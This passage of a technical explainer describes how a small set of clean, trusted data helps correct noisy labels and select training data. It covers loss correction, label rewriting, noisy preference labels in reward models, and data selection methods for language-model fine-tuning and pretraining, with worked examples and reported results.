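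The crucial assumption is that every weight settles at a value above zero. In the example, if the wrong label's weight is exactly zero, the second input never contributes and training ends at (1, 0, 0). Zhang, Holtz and colleagues say this assumption is where the earlier analysis differs from their own theory, in which mislabelled images have a weight of exactly zero throughout the filtering phase. They also point out that the earlier analysis ignores how the clean set influences the weights.

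The two results are compatible because they describe different stages of training. The 2025 theory guarantees zero weights only until the network has fitted the clean set. If the weights of mislabelled images then rise and settle above zero, the 2022 result applies, and a sufficiently wide network trained for long enough will memorise the wrong labels. Meta-Weight-Net is especially vulnerable because its weights can get close to zero but never reach it. In the table above, its last-epoch accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower than that of ordinary training for all three kinds of noise.

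Both theories concern linear or extremely wide networks, and Zhai and colleagues also assume no early stopping. Their result is therefore more a reason to combine reweighting with early stopping than an objection to reweighting. A small positive weight delays memorisation, which gives the network more time to learn from correct labels, and held-out clean images can show when to stop. Another option is to drop an image permanently once its weight reaches zero. This prevents wrongly labelled images from re-entering training late on, but it also loses any correctly labelled images dropped by mistake.

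## How can a clean set correct for label errors?

Reweighting can only make a wrong label count for less, but a wrong label can also be informative. If 70% of cats and only 40% of dogs are labelled "dog", that label is evidence that an image shows a cat. Loss correction uses this evidence by leaving the noisy labels unchanged and accounting for the pattern of errors when comparing the network's predictions with them.

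### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Suppose the noise matrix for cats and dogs is:

| Correct class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the classes are equally common, 65% of the labels are wrong. Now suppose a network gives an image a 90% probability of being a cat. Given the matrix, it should expect the label "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.33 and the label "dog" with probability 0.67. In general, if $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class $i$, the expected probability of observing label $j$ is

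$$\tilde p_j = \sum_i p_i\, T_{ij}$$

The corrected loss is $-\ln \tilde p_j$, where $j$ is the observed label. If this image is labelled "dog", its loss is $-\ln 0.67$, or 0.40, and making the network more confident that the image shows a cat lowers the loss. After training, the matrix is no longer needed, because $p$ is already a prediction of the correct class.

The correction works because the calculation can be reversed. If a share $s$ of images like this one are labelled "cat", then $s = 0.6 - 0.3p$, where $p$ is the probability of a cat, so $p = (0.6 - s)/0.3$. A share of 0.33 can only mean $p = 0.9$. A matrix that allows this is called invertible. Correct labels don't have to be in the majority, or even be the most common, for the matrix to be invertible.

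Fully uniform noise redraws every label at random from all the classes, so the labels carry no information about the true classes. With two classes, both rows of the matrix become (0.5, 0.5), and the expected labels are the same whatever the network predicts. The loss is always 0.69 and its gradient is zero. By contrast, if every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", all the labels are wrong but no information is lost.

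Even an invertible matrix can be nearly useless, because inverting it can magnify errors in the observed proportions. With ten classes and 80% uniform noise, those errors are multiplied by nine, the same factor as when estimating accuracy from noisy labels. In the cat-and-dog example the factor is 3.3, so a 3-point error in $s$ becomes a 10-point error in $p$.

Loss correction doesn't prevent memorisation, so early stopping is still useful. For a single image labelled "cat", the corrected loss is lowest when the network is certain that the image shows a dog. A network that fitted every training image this way would be wrong about the 30% of cats labelled "cat" and the 40% of dogs labelled "dog".

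### Gold Loss Correction

In practice, the noise matrix is unknown. If the clean images also had noisy labels, we could count how often each correct class received each noisy label. Gold Loss Correction, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, estimates the matrix without a second set of labels:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels as usual. Its outputs estimate the probability of each observed label, not of each correct class.
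2. Run this network on the clean images. For each class, average the predicted probabilities over the clean images of that class. The result is one row of the matrix.
3. Train a new network on the noisy images with the corrected loss.
4. During the same training run, also train the new network on the clean images, using the ordinary loss.

If $A_i$ is the set of clean images of class $i$ and $f_j(x)$ is the first network's probability for label $j$, step 2 is

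$$\hat T_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x \in A_i} f_j(x)$$

For example, if the first network assigns the label "dog" probabilities of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 for three cats in the clean set, the average is 0.7, so the estimated cat row is (0.3, 0.7).

Averaging the network's probabilities is important because counting its top choices can miss the noise. Under 80% uniform noise, the top choice of a network that has learned the pattern is always correct, so counting top choices would give a noise estimate of zero.

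With ten classes, the clean set is used to estimate only 90 numbers, because each row of the transition matrix adds up to 1, while one-step reweighting has to find a weight for each of 50,000 images. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) bounds the error in each entry of the matrix, and the part of the bound that depends on the clean set is Hoeffding's inequality. For 100 clean images per class, that part gives a margin of 13.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Averages of predicted probabilities are usually more precise than that. If the network's "dog" probability has a standard deviation of 10 points among cat images, the average over 100 of them has a standard error of 1 point. More clean images won't remove a systematic error in the first network, though.

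Hendrycks and colleagues tested how much errors in the estimated matrix matter, using CIFAR-100 with flip noise and 2,500 clean images. Using the true matrix instead lowered the test error, averaged over noise strengths, by only about 1 point. Correcting the first network's overconfidence made no difference. One possible reason is that an overconfident network's predicted probabilities can still have the right averages, since a network that has memorised its labels tends to mislabel new images at about the rates in the noise matrix (see the section on early stopping).

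### What the method assumes

Step 2 assumes that the observed label and the correct label are conditionally independent given the image. This means that once you know the image, knowing the correct label doesn't help you predict the observed one. The assumption is plausible when annotators see only the image, and it always holds if each image has only one possible correct label.

The assumption fails if some images are ambiguous and the errors depend on the correct label. Suppose half the images of each animal are clear, and the rest are so blurry that each is equally likely to show a cat or a dog. If errors follow the matrix above, the first network learns to predict the label "cat" with probability 0.3 for clear cats, 0.6 for clear dogs and 0.45 for blurry images. Averaging by class gives 0.375 for cats and 0.525 for dogs. The estimated gap between the rows is then 0.15 instead of 0.3,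 so the correction will overshoot.

Step 3 also assumes that the same matrix applies to every image. In the earlier example, 55% of blurry trucks and 5% of sharp ones are labelled "automobile", and the matrix entry is 30%. An ordinary network would call the blurry trucks automobiles, because that is their most common label. If automobiles are always labelled correctly, the correction raises the probability of "truck" to 0.45/0.7, or 64%, so the network classifies blurry trucks correctly even though 30% is not the true error rate for either kind of truck. But if 75% of blurry trucks were mislabelled, the matrix entry would be 40% and the corrected probability only 0.25/0.6, or 42%, so the network would still call them automobiles.

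Hendrycks and colleagues tested labels that satisfy the first assumption but not the second. They briefly trained a classifier on clean labels, then drew noisy labels at random from its predicted probabilities. The classifier did not use the correct label when producing a noisy one, but its errors varied from image to image. On CIFAR-10, only 40% of these labels were correct. With 500 clean images, Gold Loss Correction had a test error of 26.9%, barely better than the 28.3% of ordinary training. With 2,500, its error was 21.9%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, where 7% of the labels were correct, 5,000 clean images reduced the error from 66.0% to 56.6%.

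### Why noisy labels alone can't identify the matrix

*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) explains that if the transition matrix is known, the noisy labels determine the probability of each correct class. If it is unknown, different combinations of matrix and class probabilities can produce exactly the same noisy labels, so more noisy data won't show which combination is right. *Dual T* (2020) also describes the matrix as unidentifiable from noisy data without any knowledge of the clean labels.

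Methods without clean data have to add an assumption. They commonly assume that the matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning roughly that examples of each class are more likely to get the correct label than any other label. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) relies on this assumption, and *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) still uses a version of it. The cat-and-dog matrix violates it in both rows.

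Forward correction, an earlier method that Hendrycks and colleagues used as a baseline, can swap the matrix's rows. It takes an image to which the first network gives a very high "dog" probability, assumes the image really is a dog, and uses the network's probabilities for it as the dog row. In the example, the images with the highest "dog" probability are cats, so the method assigns (0.3, 0.7) to dogs and (0.6, 0.4) to cats. The resulting matrix looks reasonable, with a noise rate of 35%, but a network trained with it will classify cats as dogs. Averaging the first network's probabilities over a handful of clean cat images would correct the swap.

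### The 2018 experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks at eleven noise strengths, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and plotted the test error against the strength. They reported the area under this curve, which is roughly the average percentage error across all strengths, so lower is better. The table gives their results with 5% trusted data, or 2,500 clean images.

| Area under the error curve | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, flip | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, flip |
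|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.9 | 53.3 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Forward correction | 9.1 | 38.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| One-step reweighting | 30.5 | 21.9 | 68.5 | 67.2 |
| Gold Loss Correction | 9.0 | 6.6 | 42.4 | 27.1 |

Knowing which labels were clean made almost no difference to loss correction under uniform noise on CIFAR-10 (an area of 9.0 against 9.1), but it reduced the area from 38.6 to 6.6 under flip noise. Forward correction's assumption holds under uniform noise but fails under flip noise above 50%.

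Forward correction's training data included the 2,500 clean examples but didn't mark them as clean. The comparison therefore isolates the value of knowing which examples are clean.

The effect is even clearer on IMDB film reviews, which the network had to classify as positive or negative. With two classes, a method that uses only noisy labels can't distinguish 70% of labels being flipped from 30% being flipped with the class names swapped, so a 20% error in one case means an 80% error in the other. Its average error over all noise strengths should therefore be about 50%. Ordinary training and forward correction both averaged 49.2%, while Gold Loss Correction averaged 25.2%.

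Most of the gain came from the better matrix, not from training on the clean images directly. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried forward correction with the ordinary loss on the clean images, as in step 4. This combination scored 47.8 on CIFAR-10 with flip noise, worse than forward correction alone. When they estimated the matrix by counting the first network's top choices on the clean images, the score was 8.1 under flip noise but 22.4 under uniform noise, where top choices are misleading.

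Clean labels therefore help loss correction most when the most common label for some class is a wrong one. The gain is smaller when errors are less severe. On the Clothing1M shopping photographs, most of which have correct labels, Gold Loss Correction reached 80.7% accuracy with 50,000 clean images, compared with 79.0% for forward correction under the same training procedure.

These results are from 2018, and areas average over mild and severe noise, so they don't show how each method performs at, say, 80%.

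### Learning to rewrite labels

A noise matrix treats every image labelled "dog" the same way. Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021), in *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, replace it with a small label correction network. This network takes an image's features and noisy label and outputs a new probability for every class. The main network then trains on these probabilities instead of the noisy label.

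The correction network can't learn directly from the noisy images, because their correct labels are unknown. It learns through bilevel optimisation, like the weights in the previous section. If $g_\alpha$ is the correction network and $f_w$ the main one, the method seeks

$$\min_\alpha \sum_{\text{clean}} \ell\big(y, f_{w^*(\alpha)}(x)\big), \qquad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_w \sum_{\text{noisy}} \ell\big(g_\alpha(h(x), y'), f_w(x)\big)$$

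where $h(x)$ is the image's features, $y'$ its noisy label and $y$ a clean label. If changing the rewritten labels would reduce the main network's loss on the clean set, the correction network moves in that direction.

The correction network is more flexible than reweighting or a matrix. Reweighting can only give less weight to a truck image labelled "automobile", whereas the correction network can relabel it as a truck. It can also change the label "automobile" for blurry trucks while keeping it for real automobiles, which a single matrix can't do. However, every update depends on the clean gradient, so the signal should fade as the main network fits the clean set, as it does for reweighting.

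Zheng and colleagues made two changes to the basic method. They looked up to ten training steps ahead instead of one, which improved accuracy when the noise rate was above 60%. They also trained the main network on half of each clean batch and used the other half to evaluate the rewritten labels.

Meta label correction reached 86.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clean images, averaged over two kinds of noise and ten noise levels, compared with 86.6% for Gold Loss Correction and 65.1% for Meta-Weight-Net. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 53.7%, 50.5% and 40.0%. The gain over Gold Loss Correction was largest on questions from Yahoo Answers, at 73.7% against 68.0%. Meta label correction does better than reweighting methods such as Meta-Weight-Net partly because a method that can only discount labels has little left to learn from when most of them are wrong.

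### When the corrections are wrong

A rewritten label can be wrong too, and the main network will learn it as if it were correct. Kye and colleagues address this by combining relabelling with a noise matrix. Their method, FasTEN, has one network with two output layers. One layer predicts the noisy labels and the other predicts the correct classes. At every training step, the method:

- draws a batch with equal numbers of clean images per class, and averages the noisy layer's predictions to estimate the matrix
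- trains the other layer on clean images directly and on noisy images through the matrix
- replaces the label of any noisy image for which that layer's confidence exceeds a threshold.

Relabelling changes the noise rate, so a matrix estimated once at the start would go out of date. FasTEN re-estimates the matrix at every step from the current labels. If many of the new labels are wrong, the matrix should reflect that, and the network will rely on them less. Kye and colleagues corrupted the new labels to test this. The accuracy of meta label correction fell steeply, while FasTEN did no worse than without relabelling, even when the corrections were useless.

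They also compared the methods using the same network and 1,000 clean images:

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, 80% uniform | CIFAR-100, 80% uniform | CIFAR-10, 40% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Weight-Net | 56.6% | 19.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold Loss Correction | 67.4% | 20.4% | 89.8% |
| Meta label correction | 71.9% | 12.9% | 90.3% |
| FasTEN | 79.5% | 37.4% | 90.4% |

The choice of method made a large difference at 80% noise, but under 40% flip noise the top three methods were within a point of each other. FasTEN trained 1.5 to 6.6 times faster than the methods it was timed against, because it needs only one backward pass per step.

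Meta label correction did worse here than Gold Loss Correction at every noise level on CIFAR-100, although Zheng and colleagues had found that it did better on average. The clean set here has only ten CIFAR-100 images per class, and a correction network has to learn many more parameters from them than a matrix estimate does. The two studies also used different networks, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

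### Errors that vary between examples: CleanRM

The same problem arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate a response, then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Errors in people's ratings can carry over into the language model's behaviour.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic tool to look for likely errors in five feedback datasets. The tool flagged between 1.4% and 6.1% of the ratings in three of them, but 39.0% and 47.8% in the other two. These are estimates, and a flagged rating may reflect an unusual opinion rather than an error.

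Feedback error rates also vary a lot between examples. If a user asks to move a meeting to 10 AM and the response moves it to 2 PM, nearly everyone will give it a low rating. People are more likely to disagree about whether someone in distress needs practical help or sympathy. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) therefore estimates separate error rates for each example.

Each example $x$ is a prompt with a response, and its label is 1 for good or 0 for bad. There are two error rates. $\mu(x)$ is the probability that a good response is labelled bad, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that a bad response is labelled good. A network estimates both from the text. The method then converts the observed label $r$ into a recovered label:

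$$\hat r^* = \frac{r - \hat\nu(x)}{1 - \hat\mu(x) - \hat\nu(x)}$$

Suppose $\mu = 0.3$ and $\nu = 0.1$. An observed 1 becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes −0.17. Neither is a possible label, but the corrected values average to the true label. The average is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 ≈ 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

CleanRM trains the estimator by comparing the recovered labels with the clean ones using optimal transport, which matches two collections of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. Each point is a response together with its label. The difference between a noisy example and a clean one is small if their labels are close and their responses have similar meanings, as measured by a language model's internal features. The estimator adjusts its error rates to reduce the total difference, so that similar responses end up with similar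 labels.

The second stage trains the reward model with a corrected loss. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the ordinary losses for labels 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With the same error rates, the corrected loss is $1.5\,\ell_1 - 0.5\,\ell_0$ for an observed 1 and $1.17\,\ell_0 - 0.17\,\ell_1$ for an observed 0. For a good response, the average over the possible observed labels is $\ell_1$. If the error rates are correct, the corrected loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels.

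The theory for the estimation stage is weaker. An observed 1 becomes a recovered label of at least 1, and an observed 0 becomes at most 0. Any estimated noise can therefore only move a recovered label away from the clean labels, which are all 0 or 1. With squared error as the label cost, the transport cost as written is lowest when the estimated noise is zero. The paper's theorem avoids this problem by using the average recovered label for each correct label, which the algorithm can't calculate without the correct labels. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the estimates work. The actual method rescales the costs within each batch, which may change the outcome.

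They did help in the experiments. Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, which has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF, which has harmfulness ratings. They converted the ratings to 0 or 1, kept 5% of the training examples as the clean set and corrupted the rest. To make the chance of an error vary between examples, they trained a reward model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set each label's probability of flipping. The test labels stayed clean.

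The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse than that. SelectiveRM, the method from the earlier paper, drops examples whose labels disagree with those of similar responses. TrainRef was the strongest competitor with access to clean labels.

| Method | Uses clean labels | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
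| Ordinary training | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction | No | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| Gold Loss Correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| FasTEN | Yes | 0.119 | 0.437 | 0.733 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM had the highest $R^2$ on all three datasets, but several other methods had lower mean absolute error. On HelpSteer, its error was 0.163, compared with 0.119 for SelectiveRM. When Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other language models, CleanRM's lead over TrainRef on PKU-SafeRLHF shrank from 0.032 to between 0.010 and 0.017.

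Per-example error rates accounted for much of the improvement. With a single error rate for all examples, $R^2$ on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. With per-example rates but forward correction instead of the unbiased loss, it was 0.232. The simulated errors probably favoured per-example rates, since they came from a reward model's predictions and another reward model could learn to predict them, but human disagreement may be harder to predict.

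Better reward models also led to safer language models. After training with CleanRM's rewards, the language model Qwen3-8B responded safely to 79.4% of a set of adversarial requests, according to an automated judge. The figure was 74.9% with TrainRef and 66.5% with ordinary training.

Access to clean labels didn't guarantee a better result. On HelpSteer, Gold Loss Correction scored 0.076 with clean labels, while SelectiveRM scored 0.286 without them. Gold Loss Correction assumes that one matrix fits every example, and this noise violates that assumption. Clean labels also weren't needed to tell which label was usually right, because average error rates in the experiments were no higher than 20%.

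CleanRM hasn't been tested on data where a wrong label is more common than the correct one, which is where Gold Loss Correction had its largest advantage. CleanRM's theory also requires $\mu + \nu$ to be less than 1 for every example, but the two error rates in the cat-and-dog matrix are 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 1.3. The corrected loss would still be unbiased, because its algebra only needs the sum to differ from 1, but an estimator restricted to sums below 1 could never produce those rates.

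## How does a trusted set select data for language models?

A request to explain photosynthesis has many good answers, rather than one correct label like an image of a cat. For language models, the clean set is therefore a sample of what developers want, such as safe, well-written responses or solved problems from a particular subject. Researchers often call this sample a trusted set. Bad data is anything that makes the model worse on that set. It may be low-quality or harmful, but it can also be accurate and off-topic, such as a good recipe used to train a model that needs to learn algebra.

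Language models learn in two main stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, they learn from a smaller set of prompts with responses. Both stages usually use cross-entropy loss, with the actual next token as the label. A model with a low loss on the trusted set assigns high probability to the trusted responses, but it may not write good responses itself.

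CleanRM could correct ratings because each had only two possible values, good or bad. Correcting a whole response is harder, so most methods select or weight examples instead.

### Influence estimates

The influence of a training example is how much the loss on the trusted set would change if developers added the example to the training data or removed it. Measuring this directly requires training the model with and without the example, which takes 270,001 training runs for a pool of 270,000 examples.

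Influence functions avoid retraining by using a formula with $H^{-1}$, like the one in the section on weighting. For a model with 7 billion parameters, $H$ has about 49 billion billion entries. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) estimate that influence functions take the compute of two full training runs plus a term that grows with the square of the number of examples, and that Data Shapley, another way of valuing individual examples, takes the compute of 11 to 101 runs.

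An estimate that takes less computation adds up the effects of single gradient steps, using the dot product of the example's gradient and the trusted gradient, as one-step reweighting does. This still requires a lot of storage for a large model, because a gradient has one number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and 270,000 of them, one per example, take 3.8 million gigabytes.

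### Gradient similarity

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, made this approach affordable for fine-tuning. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the model for four epochs on a random 5% of the pool, and save a copy after each epoch. To save computation, train only a small add-on with less than 2% as many parameters as the model.
2. Compute every example's gradient for each saved copy, and compress it to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products.
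3. Do the same for the trusted examples, and average their gradients within each subtask.
4. Score each example by how well its gradient matches the trusted gradients.
5. Fine-tune the final model on the top-scoring 5%.

An example's influence depends on the model's parameters, which depend on the data selected for training. The first step avoids this circularity. After compression, the gradients of 270,000 examples for one saved copy of the model take up only about 4.4 gigabytes.

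The score for example $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i \cos\big(g_i^{\text{trusted}},\, u_i(z)\big)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average step size in epoch $i$ and $g_i^{\text{trusted}}$ is the average trusted gradient. $u_i(z)$ is the example's gradient as adjusted by Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales gradients using running averages of earlier ones. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

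Unlike a dot product, a cosine ignores the gradients' magnitudes. This matters because a response's gradient is an average over its tokens, and token gradients partly cancel out, so longer responses tend to have smaller gradients. If the token gradients pointed in unrelated directions, a 100-token response would have a gradient only a fifth as large as a 4-token response's. A dot product would therefore favour short responses, and Xia, Malladi and colleagues found that this made the final model markedly worse.

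If the trusted set covers several subtasks, an example's score is its highest score on any of them, so an example that helps only with questions in Korean can still be selected.

LESS selected data from a pool of about 270,000 examples using three very small trusted sets: 285 exam questions from 57 subjects (MMLU), 69 reasoning problems (BBH) and nine questions about passages in nine languages (TydiQA). Training on the selected data beat training on a random 5% of the pool by 2 to 5 percentage points, and often beat training on the whole pool. BBH has only 920 test questions, so an accuracy of 40% would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and a 2-point gain on that test alone could be luck.

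The pool combined ordinary instruction datasets and contained nothing obviously drawn from the target tasks. The experiment therefore shows that a few examples can pick out relevant data, but it provides little evidence that they can remove wrong answers.

### Weights for questions and responses

LESS scores each example before the final training begins. In bilevel data selection, the weights change as the model learns. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, give each question and its response a joint weight, $q_i$. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The aim is the same as in the section on weighting, but they combine the two nested problems into a single loss:

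$$L_{\text{trusted}}(w) + \frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell_i(w)$$

The model's parameters $w$ and the weights take turns moving downhill on this loss. (Taken literally, the formula almost ignores the untrusted data, because the weights already add up to 1 and the sum is then divided by $N$. The software presumably rescales them.)

Each update raises the weight of pairs whose loss is below the weighted average and lowers the weight of pairs whose loss is above it. If two pairs have equal weights and losses of 1 and 3, the average is 2, so the first pair gains weight and the second loses it. The trusted set affects the weights only indirectly, because the model also trains on it. As the model learns the trusted responses, similar pairs should become easier to predict and gain weight. But a pair can also have a low loss because it is trivial or the model has memorised it.

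Xiao and colleagues prove that the best solution puts all the weight on useful pairs. The proof requires only one useful pair, so it can apply even when most of the pool is bad. However, a pair counts as useful if some model can fit it perfectly while also having the lowest possible trusted loss. A network that can memorise individual examples could fit many wrong answers this way, so they would count as useful too. The proof also assumes that some model can fit the entire pool perfectly, but that none of those models has the lowest possible trusted loss. This assumption may not hold for large networks, which can often memorise both the pool and the trusted set.

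Weighting a question and its response together means losing good questions that have bad responses. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep some questions and have the model write new responses during training. In theory, each new response gets a weight proportional to the probability that the current model gives it:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{e^{-\ell_g}}{\sum_{h} e^{-\ell_h}}$$

If two responses to the same question have losses of 1 and 2, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. In practice, the algorithm instead divides a response's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, so a response that has become twice as likely gets a weight of 2. The two rules agree only if all the responses were initially equally likely, and neither rule checks whether a response is correct.

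The main experiment drew its trusted set from OpenOrca, which has detailed, step-by-step answers. The pool to select from was Alpaca-cleaned, a cleaned-up set of simple instructions. The experiment used 56,000 samples for Llama-3-8B and 9,600 for Pythia-1B, but the paper doesn't give a separate size for the trusted set.

| Loss on held-out OpenOrca data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 1.56 | 0.92 |
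| Random selection from the pool | 1.55 | 0.94 |
| LESS | 1.54 | 0.88 |
| Equal mix of pool and trusted data | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| Question weights | 1.38 | 0.80 |
| Question and response weights | 1.32 | 0.76 |

The equal mix is the fairest baseline because it also trains on trusted data. For Llama, question weights lowered the loss from 0.84 to 0.80. If these are averages per token, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 43% to 45%.

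Even that gain may not come from selection. The equal mix weights the two losses equally, while $\gamma$ rose from only 0.11 to 0.43 over three epochs, so the bilevel method nominally gave the trusted loss two to nine times as much weight as the pool loss. A mix that favored trusted data as heavily might have done as well. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their method's theoretical advantage over mixing applies when the mixing ratio is poorly tuned.

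Another experiment used a pool that included 22,000 potentially unsafe examples, with a trusted set of safe ones. Llama's loss on safe data was 0.92 with random selection or LESS, 0.88 with equal mixing and 0.85 with question weights. Rewriting the responses to the lowest-weighted 10% of questions reduced the loss to 0.82. In the main experiment, question weights took 11.75 hours for Llama, compared with 10.53 for mixing and 28.75 for LESS.

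### Selecting text for pretraining

Pretraining collections are too large to give every document its own weight. *BLISS* (Hao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network to predict how useful each document is. This resembles Meta-Weight-Net, but the small network takes the document itself as input, not just its loss.

BLISS uses a second small network, the proxy, as a stand-in for the large model. The proxy trains on documents weighted by their scores, and BLISS uses the proxy's loss on the trusted set to improve the scoring network. Hao and colleagues also train the proxy to match the large model's predictions, so that the two benefit from similar data. Removing this step lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

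Hao and colleagues split C4, a large collection of web text, into five parts. In the first round, they trained the large model on random documents. In each later round of BLISS, they trained the scoring network on a 0.1% sample of the next part, scored all the documents in that part and kept the highest-scoring 20% for the large model. The trusted set was LAMBADA, a collection of passages in which predicting the last word requires understanding the broader context. Hao and colleagues don't state how many passages they used.

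The table shows average accuracy on nine tests after training on 25 billion tokens, and total computation in units of $10^{19}$ operations. MATES is an earlier method that estimates influence from single training steps.

| Method | 410M model | Computation | 1B model | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
| LESS | 44.6% | 246.35 | – | – |
| MATES | 45.7% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |
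| BLISS | 45.9% | 8.08 | 47.9% | 19.53 |

BLISS beat random selection by about 1.5 points on average across nine tests, for both models. The paper gives standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points for these averages, but these appear to be the averages of the nine tests' standard errors. If the tests are treated as independent, the standard error of each average is about 0.45 points. The gain over random selection is therefore probably real, although this calculation leaves out variation between training runs. The differences of 0.2 and 0.4 points between BLISS and MATES could easily be due to chance.

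BLISS also used more computation than random selection, by 27% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one. With the same budgets, random selection could have trained the smaller model on about 32 billion tokens and the larger one on about 28 billion, which would have reduced its disadvantage by an unknown amount. LESS used 39 times as much computation as random selection for a gain of 0.1 points.

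Hao and colleagues reused the data chosen for the 1B model to train a 2.8B model on 15 billion tokens. The larger model reached 49.0%, compared with 47.6% when trained on data chosen by MATES. They didn't report a random baseline for this model.

The choice of trusted set also made a difference. In shorter runs with the 410M model, LAMBADA alone gave 44.7% and a mixture of LAMBADA and three other datasets gave 44.1%, so a broader trusted set isn't necessarily better.

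### Weights for conversations

A language model that negotiates a price or shops online has to plan over several turns. Records of such conversations are scarce, so developers often add synthetic ones, whose quality varies. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) proposes BOOST, which learns a weight for each whole conversation. BOOST uses a combined loss, as Xiao and colleagues do, but computes the weights from the text with a small add-on to the model.

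Their theory describes a cost of weighting that applies to any of these methods. Uneven weights reduce the effective number of training examples, which for weights that add up to 1 is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i q_i^2}$$

A thousand equally weighted conversations have an effective sample size of 1,000. If ten of them share half the total weight and the other 990 share the rest, the effective sample size falls to about 40.

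Verma and colleagues tested BOOST on three tasks: the game Twenty Questions, car sales and online shopping. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the first two and Llama-3-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B for shopping. Half of the training conversations were synthetic. The model to be fine-tuned wrote them by continuing the openings of real conversations.

The training data covered 60% of the task categories, such as types of object or makes of car. In the remaining categories, 30% of the conversations formed the trusted set and the rest were used for evaluation. If the categories were the same size, the trusted set had about 4,800 conversations for Twenty Questions, 530 for car sales and 240 for shopping.

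The table shows rewards when training data was scarce, using Llama for the shopping task. Monte Carlo and ILQL both train a model to predict the eventual reward of each reply. ScaleBiO is an earlier bilevel method that learns only two weights, one for all the real conversations and one for all the synthetic ones.

| Task and training method | No weights | ScaleBiO | BOOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Monte Carlo | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
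| Shopping, ILQL | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Car sales, Monte Carlo | 31.08 | 41.58 | 40.92 |
| Car sales, ILQL | 25.94 | 29.06 | 34.91 |
| Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo | 1.01 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

In five of the six rows, ScaleBiO achieved more than half of BOOST's improvement over unweighted training. Individual weights helped, but most of the gain was usually possible without them.

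Some of BOOST's improvement over the unweighted baseline may not have come from the weights. BOOST trains the model directly on the trusted conversations, which come from the same categories as the evaluation, while the baseline isn't trained on those categories. For Twenty Questions with Monte Carlo training, the coefficient on the ordinary training data started at zero, so that part of the algorithm began as plain fine-tuning on the trusted set. Verma and colleagues also cut the ordinary training data for this task to 2.5%, or roughly 600 real conversations. If they left the trusted set at full size, it was about eight times as large as the remaining ordinary data. The comparison lacks a baseline trained without weights on all the data, including the trusted conversations.

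Weighting seemed to make synthetic data safer to use. Without weights, adding synthetic conversations lowered the reward in five of seven comparisons with ILQL. BOOST tended to give more weight to synthetic conversations that resembled real ones, although the correlation was weak for shopping. Synthetic conversations were less useful when there was more training data. BOOST beat a version that weighted only real conversations in three of six comparisons and lost in the other three.

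### Does selection beat random choice?

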